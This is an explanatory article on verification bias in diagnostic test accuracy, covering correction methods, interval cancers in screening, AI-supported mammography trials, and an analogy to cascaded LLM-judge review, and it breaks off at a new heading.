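| Unverified, abnormal scan | Unverified, normal scan | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All diseased | None diseased | 99.6% | 84.5% |
| None diseased | None diseased | 97.5% | 50.6% |
| All diseased | All diseased | 49.3% | 14.4% |
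| None diseased | All diseased | 13.7% | 3.1% |

The sensitivity could be anywhere from about 14% to nearly 100%. The naive sensitivity and specificity each appear in the table, but in different rows. If the sensitivity were 97.5%, the specificity would have to be at least 50.6%, so the two naive values cannot both be correct.

The last row, in which the scan is wrong about every unverified patient, is implausible, and a fairly mild assumption rules it out. If unverified patients were no more likely to have disease than verified patients with the same scan result, then *a* is at most 455 and *b* at most 139, so the sensitivity is between 58% and 99% and the specificity between 48% and 62%. These ranges are still wide, but the assumption is much easier to defend than missing at random, because it requires only that doctors didn't tend to pick the healthier patients for verification.

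### Zhou's verification ratios

Xiao-Hua Zhou's method of 1993 narrows the range further by assuming how strongly disease affects verification. It needs two ratios:

λ₁ = P(*V* = 1 | *D* = 1, *T* = 1) ÷ P(*V* = 1 | *D* = 0, *T* = 1)

λ₀ = P(*V* = 1 | *D* = 1, *T* = 0) ÷ P(*V* = 1 | *D* = 0, *T* = 0).

If λ₀ is 2, a diseased person with a negative result is twice as likely to be verified as a healthy person with a negative result. The odds of disease among verified people with negative results are then twice the odds among everyone with a negative result. Analysts divide the observed odds by λ₀, convert the corrected odds to a disease rate, and continue as in the Begg–Greenes correction. In the example with the unrecorded pain, λ₀ is about 3.4, and dividing by it turns the observed odds of 9 to 106 into the true odds of 20 to 810.

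For the heart scan, a few plausible ratios give quite different results:

| λ₁ | λ₀ | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 81.9% | 59.2% |
| 1 | 2 | 89.5% | 60.6% |
| 1 | 5 | 95.4% | 61.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 74.5% | 52.8% |
| 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 54.3% |
| 2 | 5 | 93.0% | 55.2% |

The first row is the Begg–Greenes estimate. Zhou's method reduces to Begg–Greenes only when both ratios are 1. Alonzo writes that it does so whenever the two ratios are equal, but the row with both ratios at 2 shows otherwise.

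Investigators rarely know the ratios, so analysts try a range of values and report the lowest and highest results, as Arifin and Yusof explain. An analyst who was confident that λ₁ was between 1 and 2 and λ₀ between 1 and 5 would report a sensitivity between 74.5% and 95.4%. Martinez and colleagues developed a Bayesian version that gives each ratio a probability distribution. This produces a single distribution for the sensitivity, but it still depends on the analyst's beliefs about the ratios. According to Alonzo, their method also bases its prior distributions for sensitivity and specificity on the Begg–Greenes estimates, which will tend to pull the answer back towards the missing-at-random result.

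Rotnitzky and colleagues take a similar approach for tests that give a score. The analyst chooses how much disease itself changes the odds of going unverified. A value of zero means disease status is missing at random, and repeating the calculation with other values shows how much the estimated area under the ROC curve depends on that choice.

### Estimating the effect of disease with a regression

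Kosinski and Barnhart also proposed a regression model that tries to estimate the effect of disease on verification from the data. It has three parts, each of them a logistic regression:

- the disease model, P(*D* = 1 | *X*), which describes who has the disease
- the test model, P(*T* = 1 | *D*, *X*), which describes how the test performs in diseased and healthy people
- the verification model, P(*V* = 1 | *T*, *D*, *X*), which describes who gets the gold standard.

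Multiplying the three probabilities gives the chance of any combination of disease, test result and verification. Sensitivity and specificity come directly from the test model.

Analysts can't fit the regressions in the usual way because *D* is missing for unverified patients, so they use the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. It enters each unverified patient twice, once as diseased and once as healthy, with weights that sum to 1. It then fits the three regressions, uses them to update the weights, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

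When Arifin and Yusof fitted this model to the heart scan data, they got a sensitivity of 71.2% and a specificity of 64.4%. Those results imply that 74% of the unverified patients with an abnormal scan had coronary disease, compared with 46% of the verified ones. Among patients with a normal scan, the figures are 30% for the unverified and 11% for the verified. Doctors would have been choosing their healthier patients for an invasive test over the sicker ones, which is possible but the opposite of what most people would expect.

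The counts don't support the published estimates over other solutions. With the total fixed, the table's six cells contain five independent numbers, but a model in which both disease and the scan result affect verification needs at least six parameters: the disease rate, the sensitivity, the specificity and three for verification. Many different solutions therefore fit the counts perfectly. In the published solution, having the disease multiplies a patient's odds of being verified by about 0.29. A multiplier of 1 gives the Begg–Greenes sensitivity of 81.9%, and a multiplier of 3 gives 88%. The data are equally probable under all three, so the algorithm's estimates probably depend on its starting values.

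Alonzo notes that the approach needs covariates or more than one test. Arifin and Yusof also ran the model with age as a covariate (under 60, or 60 and over) and got almost the same sensitivity, 71.3%. Two age groups provide ten independent numbers, and a model without interactions needs only nine parameters, so it can have a unique solution. But the extra information comes from assuming that disease changes the odds of verification by the same factor in both age groups, and that age shifts the scan's accuracy in a similarly simple way. The 95% confidence interval was 51% to 89% with age and 62% to 80% without it. The narrower interval looks more precise only because bootstrapping doesn't show that other solutions fit equally well.

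Alonzo says researchers can use the model to test whether statuses are missing at random, by checking whether the coefficient for disease in the verification regression is zero. The test is valid only if the rest of the model is right, and the data contain very little information about that. It therefore doesn't contradict the warning from de Groot and colleagues that the data can't establish whether statuses are missing at random. Kosinski and Barnhart write that any such adjustment involves "ultimately uncheckable assumptions". De Groot and colleagues recommend that investigators at least report how verified and unverified patients differed on recorded characteristics, which would give readers some idea of how selective the doctors were.

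| Assumption about the heart scan patients | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| None | 14% to nearly 100% |
| Unverified patients were no sicker than verified ones with the same result | 58% to 99% |
| λ₁ is between 1 and 2, and λ₀ between 1 and 5 | 74.5% to 95.4% |
| Only the scan result affected verification (Begg–Greenes) | 81.9% |
| Only the scan result and age affected verification (Begg–Greenes by group) | 84.0% |
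| Disease also affected verification, in the way the regression with age describes | 71.3% |
| Verification was completely random (naive) | 97.5% |

The ranges do not include sampling error, which is considerable because doctors found only five misses. The 95% confidence interval for the simple Begg–Greenes estimate is 68% to 93%.

Since doctors sent so few patients with normal scans for angiography, λ₀ was probably above 1 and the true sensitivity was probably higher than 82%. This is inferred from how doctors behave, not from the table.

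### A weaker check for cleared cases

Investigators sometimes avoid missing data by giving cleared cases a cheaper or safer check. They might send flagged patients for a biopsy and telephone the others a few weeks later to ask how they are. Everyone then has a recorded status, but if the investigators treat the two checks as equivalent, they introduce differential verification bias.

In Alonzo's example, suppose all 170 flagged people receive the gold standard and all 830 cleared people receive follow-up, which finds 75% of cases. If follow-up were equally likely to find every case, it would find 15 of the 20 that the test missed, and the apparent sensitivity would be 80 ÷ 95, or 84%. But the test probably missed those 20 because the disease was early or mild, and follow-up also tends to miss such disease. If it finds only 5 of them, the apparent sensitivity is 80 ÷ 85, or 94%.

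| Recorded status | Flagged, gold standard | Cleared, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 80 | 5 |
| Not diseased | 90 | 825 |

The apparent sensitivity is the same as if investigators had verified every flagged case and a quarter of the cleared ones. With that partial verification, though, specificity would have fallen to 69%, which might have made someone suspicious. Here it is 90%, because the follow-up counts the 15 undetected cases as true negatives.

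This may explain why Lijmer and colleagues found higher diagnostic odds ratios with differential verification but not with partial verification. In this example the weaker check raises the ratio from 36 to 147. If the follow-up had found half of the 20 misses, the ratio would have been 73, about twice its true value.

De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of whether doctors can rule out a broken elbow by asking the patient to straighten the arm. Patients who couldn't were supposed to have an X-ray. The others were supposed to get a structured telephone call after 7 to 10 days and return for an X-ray only if they met certain criteria. But 181 patients who could straighten the arm had an X-ray in violation of the protocol. De Groot and colleagues used these patients to make a Begg–Greenes correction, which lowered the negative predictive value from the one originally reported to below the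 97% that the test was supposed to reach.

This correction has the same weakness as the others. Those 181 patients were quite possibly X-rayed because their elbows looked worse than the rest. If so, the corrected negative predictive value is too low, and the true value is somewhere between the two figures.

The two checks may also define the condition differently. In studies of appendicitis, a pathologist examining the removed appendix can find a few inflamed cells, whereas follow-up identifies appendicitis only in patients who fail to recover. De Groot and colleagues point out that it may be more useful to know whether a patient will recover without surgery. They recommend reporting accuracy separately for each reference standard. As a statistical alternative, *Adjusting for differential-verification bias in diagnostic-accuracy studies* (2011) applies a Bayesian method to the elbow data.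 The method estimates accuracy against each reference standard and against an unobserved true status, allowing for errors in both standards.

How much bias to expect depends on who gets which check. *Evaluating diagnostic accuracy in the face of multiple reference standards* (2013) emphasises that differential verification takes many forms, which don't all carry the same risk. If a hospital used a weaker check for everyone who arrived at a weekend, for example, the choice of check would have little to do with the test result. Screening programmes depend heavily on one kind of follow-up, counting the cancers that doctors diagnose before the next screen.

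### When the gold standard is wrong

So far the gold standard itself has been free of errors. Suppose instead that it is 95% sensitive and 95% specific, and that investigators give it to all 1,000 people. If its errors have nothing to do with those of the index test, the results will be as follows:

| Gold standard verdict | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| Not diseased | 89.5 | 770.5 |

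The test's apparent sensitivity is 80.5 ÷ 140, or 57.5%, although its true sensitivity is still 80%. Most of the gap arises because the gold standard wrongly classifies 5% of the 810 healthy cleared people as diseased, which adds about 40 false "misses" to the 20 real ones. The gap widens as the disease becomes rarer. At a prevalence of 1%, the same test and gold standard would give an apparent sensitivity of about 21%.

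Independent errors therefore make a good test look bad, but shared errors can make a test look better than it is. If the gold standard detects all 80 flagged cases but only 10 of the 20 that the test missed, and makes no other mistakes, the apparent sensitivity rises from 80% to 89%. This could happen if two scans both fail to show small tumours, or if a specialist and a model both fail to recognise a new kind of fraud. Verifying every case does not prevent these distortions, because the gold standard itself makes errors.

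These faults also change how common the disease appears to be. In the example with independent errors, the prevalence appears to be 14% instead of 10%. *Examining the Association between Estimated Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (2025) studies an odd pattern in meta-analyses, in which estimates of a test's accuracy are correlated with estimates of prevalence. Other researchers had suggested that common biases might be the cause. The paper uses simulations and draws the biases as directed acyclic graphs, in which arrows show what influences what. In such a graph, one arrow would run from disease to the unrecorded pain and another from the pain to verification.

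### When the checker knows the test's verdict

A pathologist who knows that a test was positive may look harder for cancer or be more willing to call a doubtful sample malignant. If she knows the test was negative, she may lean towards calling such a sample benign.

Suppose all 1,000 people are verified by checkers who can see the test results, and this leads the checkers to call 10 of the 90 false positives diseased and 5 of the 20 misses healthy. Apparent sensitivity is then 90 ÷ 105, or 86%, and apparent specificity is 815 ÷ 895, or 91%. Both are too high, whereas selective checking by test result raises one and lowers the other. A closely related fault, which Kohn and colleagues call incorporation bias, occurs when the index test result is officially part of the gold standard.

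The remedy is to hide the test's result from the person doing the check, but published studies often don't say whether anyone did. *Can we trust published evidence on point-of-care tests for cholesterol?* reviewed studies of portable cholesterol meters. Most of them didn't make clear how investigators carried out the reference test or whether they already knew the meter's result. In one study, investigators sent the results to the participants' own doctors. The risk of bias is probably smaller for cholesterol, which a laboratory instrument measures, than for a scan or a social media post that a person has to interpret.

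The model's verdict is hard to hide from checkers who see only flagged cases. A specialist on the fraud platform would know that the model had flagged each post, even if the screen didn't show it. Mixing in some cleared posts would solve that problem and provide data on misses.

### How QUADAS-3 treats these faults

Researchers who review published accuracy studies usually judge them with QUADAS (Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies). Its second version, QUADAS-2, had a question for each of these faults. Reviewers checked whether all patients received a reference standard, whether they all received the same one, and whether the analysis included everyone. They also checked whether the reference standard was likely to classify the condition correctly, and whether the people interpreting it did not know the index test result.

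*QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, February 2026) introduced the current version of QUADAS. Reviewers now begin by describing the ideal test accuracy trial for their question. For each study, they draw a flow diagram, which should make a large group of unverified patients visible. They then judge the risk of bias in four domains: Participants, Index Test, Target Condition and Analysis. Analysis replaces the QUADAS-2 domain Flow and Timing.

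The new version also rates individual accuracy estimates instead of whole studies. According to the University of Bristol, which hosts the tool, reviewers choose the estimates once per study and then make an overall judgment of each estimate. This suits partial verification because a study that reports both a naive and a corrected sensitivity can get a different rating for each.

Early users have recorded verification problems under the Target Condition domain. *Management of suspicious nodules in lung cancer screening* rated 6 of 25 estimates as high risk, often because the test result or the appearance of the scan had determined which reference standard a patient received. *Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma*, a review of a tissue stain for a cancer mutation, rated 16 of 28 as high risk and could not judge another 4 for lack of information.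 Selective genetic verification was one of its main concerns. To judge the size and direction of the bias, which a high-risk rating doesn't show, readers need the number of flagged and cleared cases that received each kind of check and some account of why.

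## Interval cancers as a delayed check on screening

A breast screening programme can't biopsy every woman whose mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) looks normal, but it can count how many of them are later diagnosed with cancer. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screen is due. The programme follows every woman it clears, so no doctor has to choose which of them to check. Waiting for symptoms is a different and much weaker check than a biopsy, so this is a form of differential verification. It also takes two or three years to produce a result.

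### Finding the cancers that surface later

A programme finds its interval cancers by comparing its list of everyone screened with a cancer registry, a record of cancer diagnoses in a region or country. Castiglione, Visioli and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of latex agglutination faecal occult blood test in the Florence District*, did this for a bowel screening programme that tests stool for traces of blood. They matched people by name, date of birth and place of birth, and examined the records by hand when only some of these agreed.

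In the Netherlands, an algorithm links breast screening records to the national registry, according to *Detection and interval cancer rates during the transition from screen-film to digital*. The registry provisionally classifies the matched cancers, which make up 94% of the total, and the screening organisations use medical files to classify the rest. If the matching misses an interval cancer, the programme appears more sensitive than it is.

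A programme also needs rules about which cancers to count. England invites women for a mammogram every 36 months from the age of 50 until their 71st birthday. Its national guidance, *Breast screening* (updated in November 2024), defines the interval cancer rate as

invasive interval cancers within 36 months of a screen ÷ eligible women screened,

expressed per 1,000 women. Non-invasive cancers count as interval cancers but stay out of the rate. A woman who has her last routine screen at 70 remains in the count until she is 73, although the programme won't routinely invite her again. Because invitations can run late, services also review cancers that appear up to 40 months after a screen, but those after 36 months don't enter the rate.

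If a woman has a suspicious mammogram, gets the all-clear after further tests, and later turns out to have had cancer all along, the further tests missed a cancer that the mammogram had caught. The *Flemish breast cancer screening programme* counts such a cancer as an interval cancer if doctors diagnose it more than three months after the first assessment, which is right for measuring the whole programme. Castiglione and colleagues calculated sensitivity both with and without such cancers. In Florence, 16 people were found to have bowel cancer within two years of a negative stool test, and only these can be misses by the stool test itself. Another 2 were found to have it within two years of a positive test followed by a negative examination.

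In England, screening detects cancer in about 9 of every 1,000 women, and about 3 more have an interval cancer. An older government page, *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, gives a national total of about 6,000 women with interval cancers a year. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers in population* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) reviewed rates from many programmes. Most of the studies covered screening every two years and reported between 0.8 and 2.1 interval cancers per 1,000 screens, more of them in the second year than in the first. The English rate is higher, but it covers three years, so it doesn't show that English radiologists miss more cancers.

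### Re-reading the earlier mammograms

A cancer that appears two years after a normal mammogram may not have existed when the woman was screened. *The Impact of Dense Breasts on the Stage of Breast Cancer at* lists the possible explanations: the tumour may have grown quickly after the screen, it may have been present but outside the image or hidden by dense breast tissue, or it may have been visible but the reader overlooked or misjudged it.

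To tell these apart, English services go back to the old images. At least two reviewers read them independently, without seeing the mammograms from the time of diagnosis, and record anything abnormal and how suspicious it looks. Only then do they look at the later images, to confirm that the abnormality they recorded is where the cancer was. They put each case into one of these categories:

- *Satisfactory*: the mammogram looked normal or benign, and there was no reason to call the woman back.
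- *Satisfactory with learning points*: the reviewers can see signs of cancer with hindsight, but not every reader would have called her back.
- *Unsatisfactory*: the cancer was obvious, and every reviewer would have called her back.
- *Unclassifiable*: the later images are unavailable, or the service had already called her back about the same breast.

If the reviewers disagree about whether a cancer was obvious, the case goes into the "learning points" category. According to the guidance, about 80% of women with interval cancers had no visible cancer on the earlier mammogram, about 13% had signs too subtle for most readers to detect, and about 7% had a cancer that most readers would have detected. Combining these shares with the English detection rate of 9 per 1,000 gives very different sensitivities, depending on what counts as a miss.

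| Interval cancers counted as misses | Misses per 1,000 women | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Those most readers would have detected | 0.2 | 98% |
| Those with any visible sign | 0.6 | 94% |
| All of them | 3.0 | 75% |

The 98% measures how rarely readers overlook a fairly clear cancer. The 75% is the share of cancers diagnosed over three years that screening found. Neither figure is the share of cancers present on the day of the mammogram that screening detected. Calculating that would require dividing the 80% with nothing visible into tumours that did not exist yet and tumours that a mammogram could not show, which rereading the same images can't do.

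The reviewers also know that every woman whose images they read got cancer, so they may be quicker to call a faint shadow suspicious. Withholding the later mammograms reduces this hindsight bias, but the guidance doesn't require services to mix in images from women who didn't get cancer.

### Two formulas for sensitivity

Researchers calculate sensitivity from interval cancers in two ways. The *detection method* is the ordinary formula, with interval cancers in place of misses:

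sensitivity = screen-detected cancers ÷ (screen-detected cancers + interval cancers).

The *incidence method* compares the interval cancers with the number of cancers that doctors would have diagnosed in the same people, over the same period, if nobody had screened them:

sensitivity = 1 − (interval cancers ÷ expected cancers).

The sensitivity would be 0% if screening found nothing, because as many cancers would surface as without it, and 100% if screening found every cancer that was about to surface, because there would be no interval cancers.

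The Florence programme detected 65 cancers from 27,503 stool tests and had 16 interval cancers, so the detection method gives a sensitivity of 65 ÷ 81, or 80%. For the incidence method, Castiglione and colleagues multiplied the total time people of each age and sex had been under observation by the cancer rates in the Tuscan registry. They expected 61 cancers, which gives a sensitivity of 1 − 16 ÷ 61, or 74%.

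Slow-growing tumours explain much of the difference between the two methods. Suppose a test detects 70% of the tumours present when people are screened. Of the tumours present, 60 would cause symptoms before the next screen and the rest would take longer. Another 10 tumours start after the screen and cause symptoms before the next one. More slow tumours are present at a first screen because they have been accumulating for years.

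| | Later screen | First screen |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours that would surface before the next screen | 60 | 60 |
| Slower tumours | 40 | 140 |
| Detected by the test (70%) | 70 | 140 |
| Interval cancers (18 missed, 10 new) | 28 | 28 |
| Sensitivity, detection method | 71% | 83% |
| Sensitivity, incidence method | 60% | 60% |

The detection method is nearly right for the later screen, but only because two errors almost cancel. It leaves out 12 slow tumours that the test missed, because they do not surface in time to be counted, and it counts as misses 10 new tumours that the test could not have found. At the first screen the error from slow tumours is much larger, and the estimate rises to 83% although the test is no better. A slow tumour counts as a true positive if the test flags it but doesn't count as a miss if the test clears it. The incidence method avoids this problem by leaving out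 slow tumours altogether, but it still counts the new tumours as misses, so its estimate is too low.

Real programmes show the same pattern. In *A simple way to measure the burden of interval cancers in breast*, Andersen, Törnberg and colleagues (2014) collected the numbers for both methods from 12 European breast screening programmes. In Copenhagen, the first round of mammograms detected 360 cancers in 30,362 women, followed by 52 interval cancers. Sensitivity was 87% by the detection method and 66% by the incidence method. In a later round, when most women had been screened before, the figures were 75% and 60%. Before screening began, doctors in Copenhagen diagnosed about 2.5 breast cancers a year per 1,000 women in the screened age group. The first mammograms found 11.9 per 1,000, nearly five years' worth, while the interval cancers had only two years to appear.

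Screening detects some tumours that would never have caused symptoms in the person's lifetime, which is called overdiagnosis. Overdiagnosis can lead to unnecessary treatment, yet it raises the sensitivity calculated by the detection method. Andersen and colleagues think the effect is small in breast screening. They cite estimates from Denmark and Florence that 1% to 5% of breast cancers are overdiagnosed, and attribute most higher estimates to inadequate adjustment.

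Overdiagnosis may matter more in lung screening. *Sensitivity and specificity of lung cancer screening using chest low-dose computed tomography* (Toyoda, Nakayama and colleagues, 2008) compared CT scans with chest X-rays in Osaka, and which test came out better depended on the formula used.

| | Screen-detected | Interval | Expected | Detection method | Incidence method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
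| CT scan | 40 | 5 | 24.4 | 88.9% | 79.5% |
| Chest X-ray | 29 | 8 | 59.3 | 78.3% | 86.5% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the reversal has a plausible cause. CT found 13 cancers in people who had never smoked, when Toyoda and colleagues expected only 1.7. All 13 were adenocarcinomas in the outer part of the lung, a type that tends to grow slowly. They raised CT's estimated sensitivity only under the detection method, not the incidence method.

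The published incidence-based sensitivity figures are probably too high for both tests. Toyoda and colleagues counted interval cancers for one year after each screen but appear to have calculated expected cancers over the whole follow-up period, which was about two years per CT scan. Matching the periods would lower the sensitivity to roughly 59% for CT and 78% for X-ray.

### Estimating what would have happened without screening

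The incidence method handles slow tumours better, but it needs the cancer rate expected without screening, which nobody can observe once a programme has invited everyone of the right age. All 12 programmes in the breast screening comparison instead used the rate from just before screening began. Breast cancer was becoming more common, so the old rate gave too few expected cancers and made sensitivity look too low. Norway's estimate of only 49% had a further problem, because the women were on average two years older when their interval cancers appeared than the women used for the comparison rate.

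People who accept a screening invitation may also have a different cancer risk from people who ignore it. About half of those invited in Florence took the test. If those who did were 20% more likely to get bowel cancer than the registry rates imply, the expected number of cancers would be 73 instead of 61, and sensitivity would be 78% instead of 74%.

A randomised trial with an unscreened control group solves both problems, because the control group supplies the expected number directly. For an established programme, Andersen and colleagues recommend the detection method as more practical, provided first screens are kept separate from later ones. European guidelines for breast screening use the incidence method, while those for bowel screening recommend the detection method, which *Future Prospects of Colorectal Cancer Screening* criticises for overestimating sensitivity. A breast programme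 and a bowel programme that both report a sensitivity of 75% may therefore not be equally good at finding cancer.

Both formulas also depend on how long the programme waits. In Florence, the incidence method gave a sensitivity of 83% for the first year after the test and 62% for the second. The detection method gave 92% with one year of follow-up and 80% with two. Waiting longer reveals more of the slow tumours that the test missed, but it also brings in more tumours that began after the test, so no length of follow-up removes both errors.

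### The MASAI trial

These problems matter less when investigators compare two ways of screening by randomly assigning people to one or the other. Both groups then have the same underlying risk, follow-up and definition of an interval cancer. Swedish researchers did this in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which enrolled women between April 2021 and December 2022.

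In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's other group, AI software first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, and the software also marked suspicious areas for them. This saves radiologists much reading, but if the software gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist has a chance to catch it.

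In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. They counted cancers that appeared between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. The analysis included 105,915 women, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group. The interval cancer counts in this table are calculated from the published rates.

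| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen-detected cancers | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The trial used the detection method. Sensitivity was 338 ÷ (338 + 82), or 80.5%, with AI and 262 ÷ (262 + 93), or 73.8%, without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

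About two-thirds of the 6.7-point gain in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers detected at screening. The AI group's sensitivity would have been 78.4% if it had detected its 338 cancers but had the other group's 93 interval cancers. It would have been 76.2% if it had detected the other group's 262 cancers but had its own 82 interval cancers.

The evidence for fewer interval cancers is weak. The ratio of the AI-supported rate to the standard rate was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect of AI could be anywhere from a reduction of about a third to an increase of almost a fifth. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that the AI-supported rate was not more than 20% higher than the standard rate, and the upper limit of 1.18 just meets that target. The trial is good evidence that giving low-risk mammograms to a single reader, with AI support, did not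 cause a large increase in interval cancers, but it doesn't establish that AI reduced them.

The incidence method would show a smaller and less certain improvement. Because the two groups were randomised, the number of cancers expected without screening is the same for both, so interval cancers as a share of that number differ by the same ratio of 0.88. If the standard group's sensitivity were also 73.8% by this method, the AI group's would be 76.9%, with a confidence interval of 69% to 83%.

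AI-supported screening detected 76 more cancers than standard screening but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have surfaced before the next screen, there would have been about 76 fewer. Even the most favourable end of the confidence interval reported by The ASCO Post, a difference of 0.70 per 1,000 women, corresponds to only 37 fewer. Many of the extra cancers were therefore probably slow-growing. Some would have turned up at the next screen or later, and finding these early may have helped the women. Others may never have caused harm. The next round of screening could help to distinguish these explanations, because early detection should leave fewer cancers to find in that round, whereas overdiagnosis would not.

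The interval cancers in the AI group also included fewer of the kinds that worry doctors most. There were 75 invasive cancers compared with 89, 38 cancers larger than two centimetres compared with 48, and 43 non-luminal A cancers compared with 59. Luminal A is usually the least aggressive subtype. Gommers and colleagues present these results as descriptive. All three differences favour the AI group, but chance could easily have produced any one of them.

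Kristina Lång, the trial's lead researcher, told Bloomberg that the interval cancer rate is "a very good measure" of how effective screening is, and that researchers use it because deaths from breast cancer take so long to assess. The same report, The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, lists the trial's limits. The trial tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country, and most of the radiologists were experienced. A less experienced radiologist reading alone might miss more of what the software misses.

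A much larger trial is under way in England. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported its launch in November 2026, with plans to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. If the trial assigns them evenly to screening with and without AI, and interval cancers appear at the usual English rate, a ratio of 0.88 would have a confidence interval of roughly 0.81 to 0.96. That would be enough to distinguish a real reduction from chance. But women in England are screened every three years, so a full count of interval cancers would not be ready until about 2032.

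### ScreenTrustMRI

Researchers can find missed cancers sooner by giving some of the cleared women a better test, such as magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which detects tumours that mammograms miss but is too expensive to offer to everyone. The ScreenTrustMRI trial in Stockholm used AI to choose which women with normal mammograms should have an MRI. According to its protocol, *Image analysis with artificial intelligence to increase precision in breast cancer screening*, the AI score gives equal weight to three predictions from the mammogram: how likely the breast tissue is to hide a tumour, how likely the woman is to develop cancer, and whether the mammogram already shows signs of cancer.

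Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, reports that researchers scored the mammograms of 59,810 women with normal results and classified 4,555 (7.6%) as high-risk. Of these, 1,315 joined the randomised part of the trial, which offered MRI to one group and only ordinary screening to the other. The main outcome was "early detection failure" within 27 months, defined as an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 millimetres, or cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes.

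Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI in Breast*, reports a failure rate of 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without it. These rates are based on about 3 failures with MRI and 18 without, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. Interval cancers alone fell by 19.4 per 1,000. In DENSE, an earlier Dutch trial that chose women for MRI because they had extremely dense breasts, interval cancers fell by 4.1 per 1,000. Researchers don't yet know whether the Stockholm approach saves lives or is worth its cost.

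The trial also gives some idea of how many missed cancers follow-up fails to reveal. CancerNetwork's *AI-Based Score May Detect Missed Cancers After Negative Mammography* describes earlier results in which MRI found 64.4 cancers per 1,000 examinations, more than twice the rate of early detection failure among the women who did not have MRI. Some of the extra cancers found by MRI would have been caught while still small at the next mammogram, and some might never have caused symptoms. A tumour that MRI finds after a normal mammogram was probably already there when the mammogram was taken, so MRI gives a closer measure of what the mammogram missed than follow-up does.

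However, this trial can't show how many cancers mammography misses among all the women it clears, because the researchers chose women at high risk of having them. Applying the failure rate of 26.1 per 1,000 to all 59,810 women would predict about 1,560 failures. Gudmundsson reports that the rate among women the AI classified as low-risk was just under 3 per 1,000. Using each group's own rate gives about 120 failures among the high-risk women and 160 among the others, or 280 in total. A Begg–Greenes correction produces the same error, applying one rate to everybody, when doctors check the patients who worry them and don't record why.

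These figures also show why a targeted search can find many misses and still leave most undetected. Low-risk women were about a ninth as likely as high-risk women to have a failure, but there were 12 times as many of them, so they accounted for more than half of the failures. Offering MRI to every high-risk woman would find none of the failures in the low-risk group.

The failure rate among the low-risk women comes from ordinary follow-up, which finds only the cancers that cause symptoms or that the next mammogram detects. To estimate how many cancers were present at the original mammogram, the researchers would also need to scan a random sample of the 55,255 low-risk women with MRI. Scanning 1,000 of them might find only a few cancers.

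## How the bias arises in cascaded AI review

In the MASAI trial, software scored each mammogram, and the score decided whether one or two radiologists would read it. Review cascades for text work similarly. An automated judge, usually a language model, assesses every item, which might be a post on a platform or an answer from another AI system. The judge escalates some items to crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay and usually have no specialist training, and the crowd workers escalate some of those to experts.

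| Medical study | Review cascade |
|---|---|
| Index test | The judge, the crowd workers, or both together |
| Positive result | A flag |
| Referral for a biopsy | Escalation to an expert |
| Gold standard | The expert's verdict |
| Patient with no biopsy | Item that no expert reads |

A platform also introduces differential verification bias if it accepts crowd workers' verdicts as the truth for the items they clear, while experts decide the rest.

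### Escalating what the judge flags

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 items are faulty. The judge flags 700 of the faulty items and 1,980 of the sound ones. Crowd workers review all 2,680 flagged items and send 630 faulty items and 396 sound ones to experts, who make no mistakes.

| | Faulty | Sound | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| Flagged by the judge | 700 | 1,980 | 26% |
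| Passed on by crowd workers | 630 | 396 | 61% |

The experts confirm that 630 of the 1,026 items they read are faulty. The judge flagged all 630 and the crowd workers escalated them all, so both look 100% sensitive on the expert-reviewed items. The judge's actual sensitivity is 70%, and the crowd workers caught 90% of the faulty items they saw, so the cascade catches 70% × 90% = 63% of faulty items. The other 370 faulty items don't appear in the experts' results because the judge cleared 300 of them and the crowd workers cleared 70.

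Adding crowd workers to the cascade makes those results look better. If the judge had sent its flags straight to the experts, the experts would have confirmed 26% of them instead of 61%, but the cascade would have caught 70% of the faults instead of 63%. The crowd workers save the experts a lot of reading, which may be worth the extra misses.

Having experts check the items that the crowd workers cleared fixes only part of the problem. If experts read a random tenth of these 1,654 items, they would expect to find about 7 faults. Scaling up gives 70 misses and a sensitivity of 630 ÷ 700, or 90%. This estimate is right for the crowd workers on the items they saw, but someone could easily mistake it for the sensitivity of the whole cascade. The judge would still look 100% sensitive, because it had flagged every item in the sample.

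Even the crowd workers' 90% sensitivity applies only to faults that the judge can detect, which are probably the more obvious ones. If the workers would have caught only half of the 300 faults that the judge missed, their sensitivity across all 1,000 faulty items would be 78%.

The platform can also misread changes over time. Suppose experts confirm only 315 faults the following month. There may be half as many faulty items, or the judge may be catching half as many because people have learned to write posts that it misses. The experts would confirm 315 of 713 items in the first case and 315 of 711 in the second, so the platform could easily conclude that the site was cleaner when its judge had become much worse.

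### Escalating what the judge is unsure about

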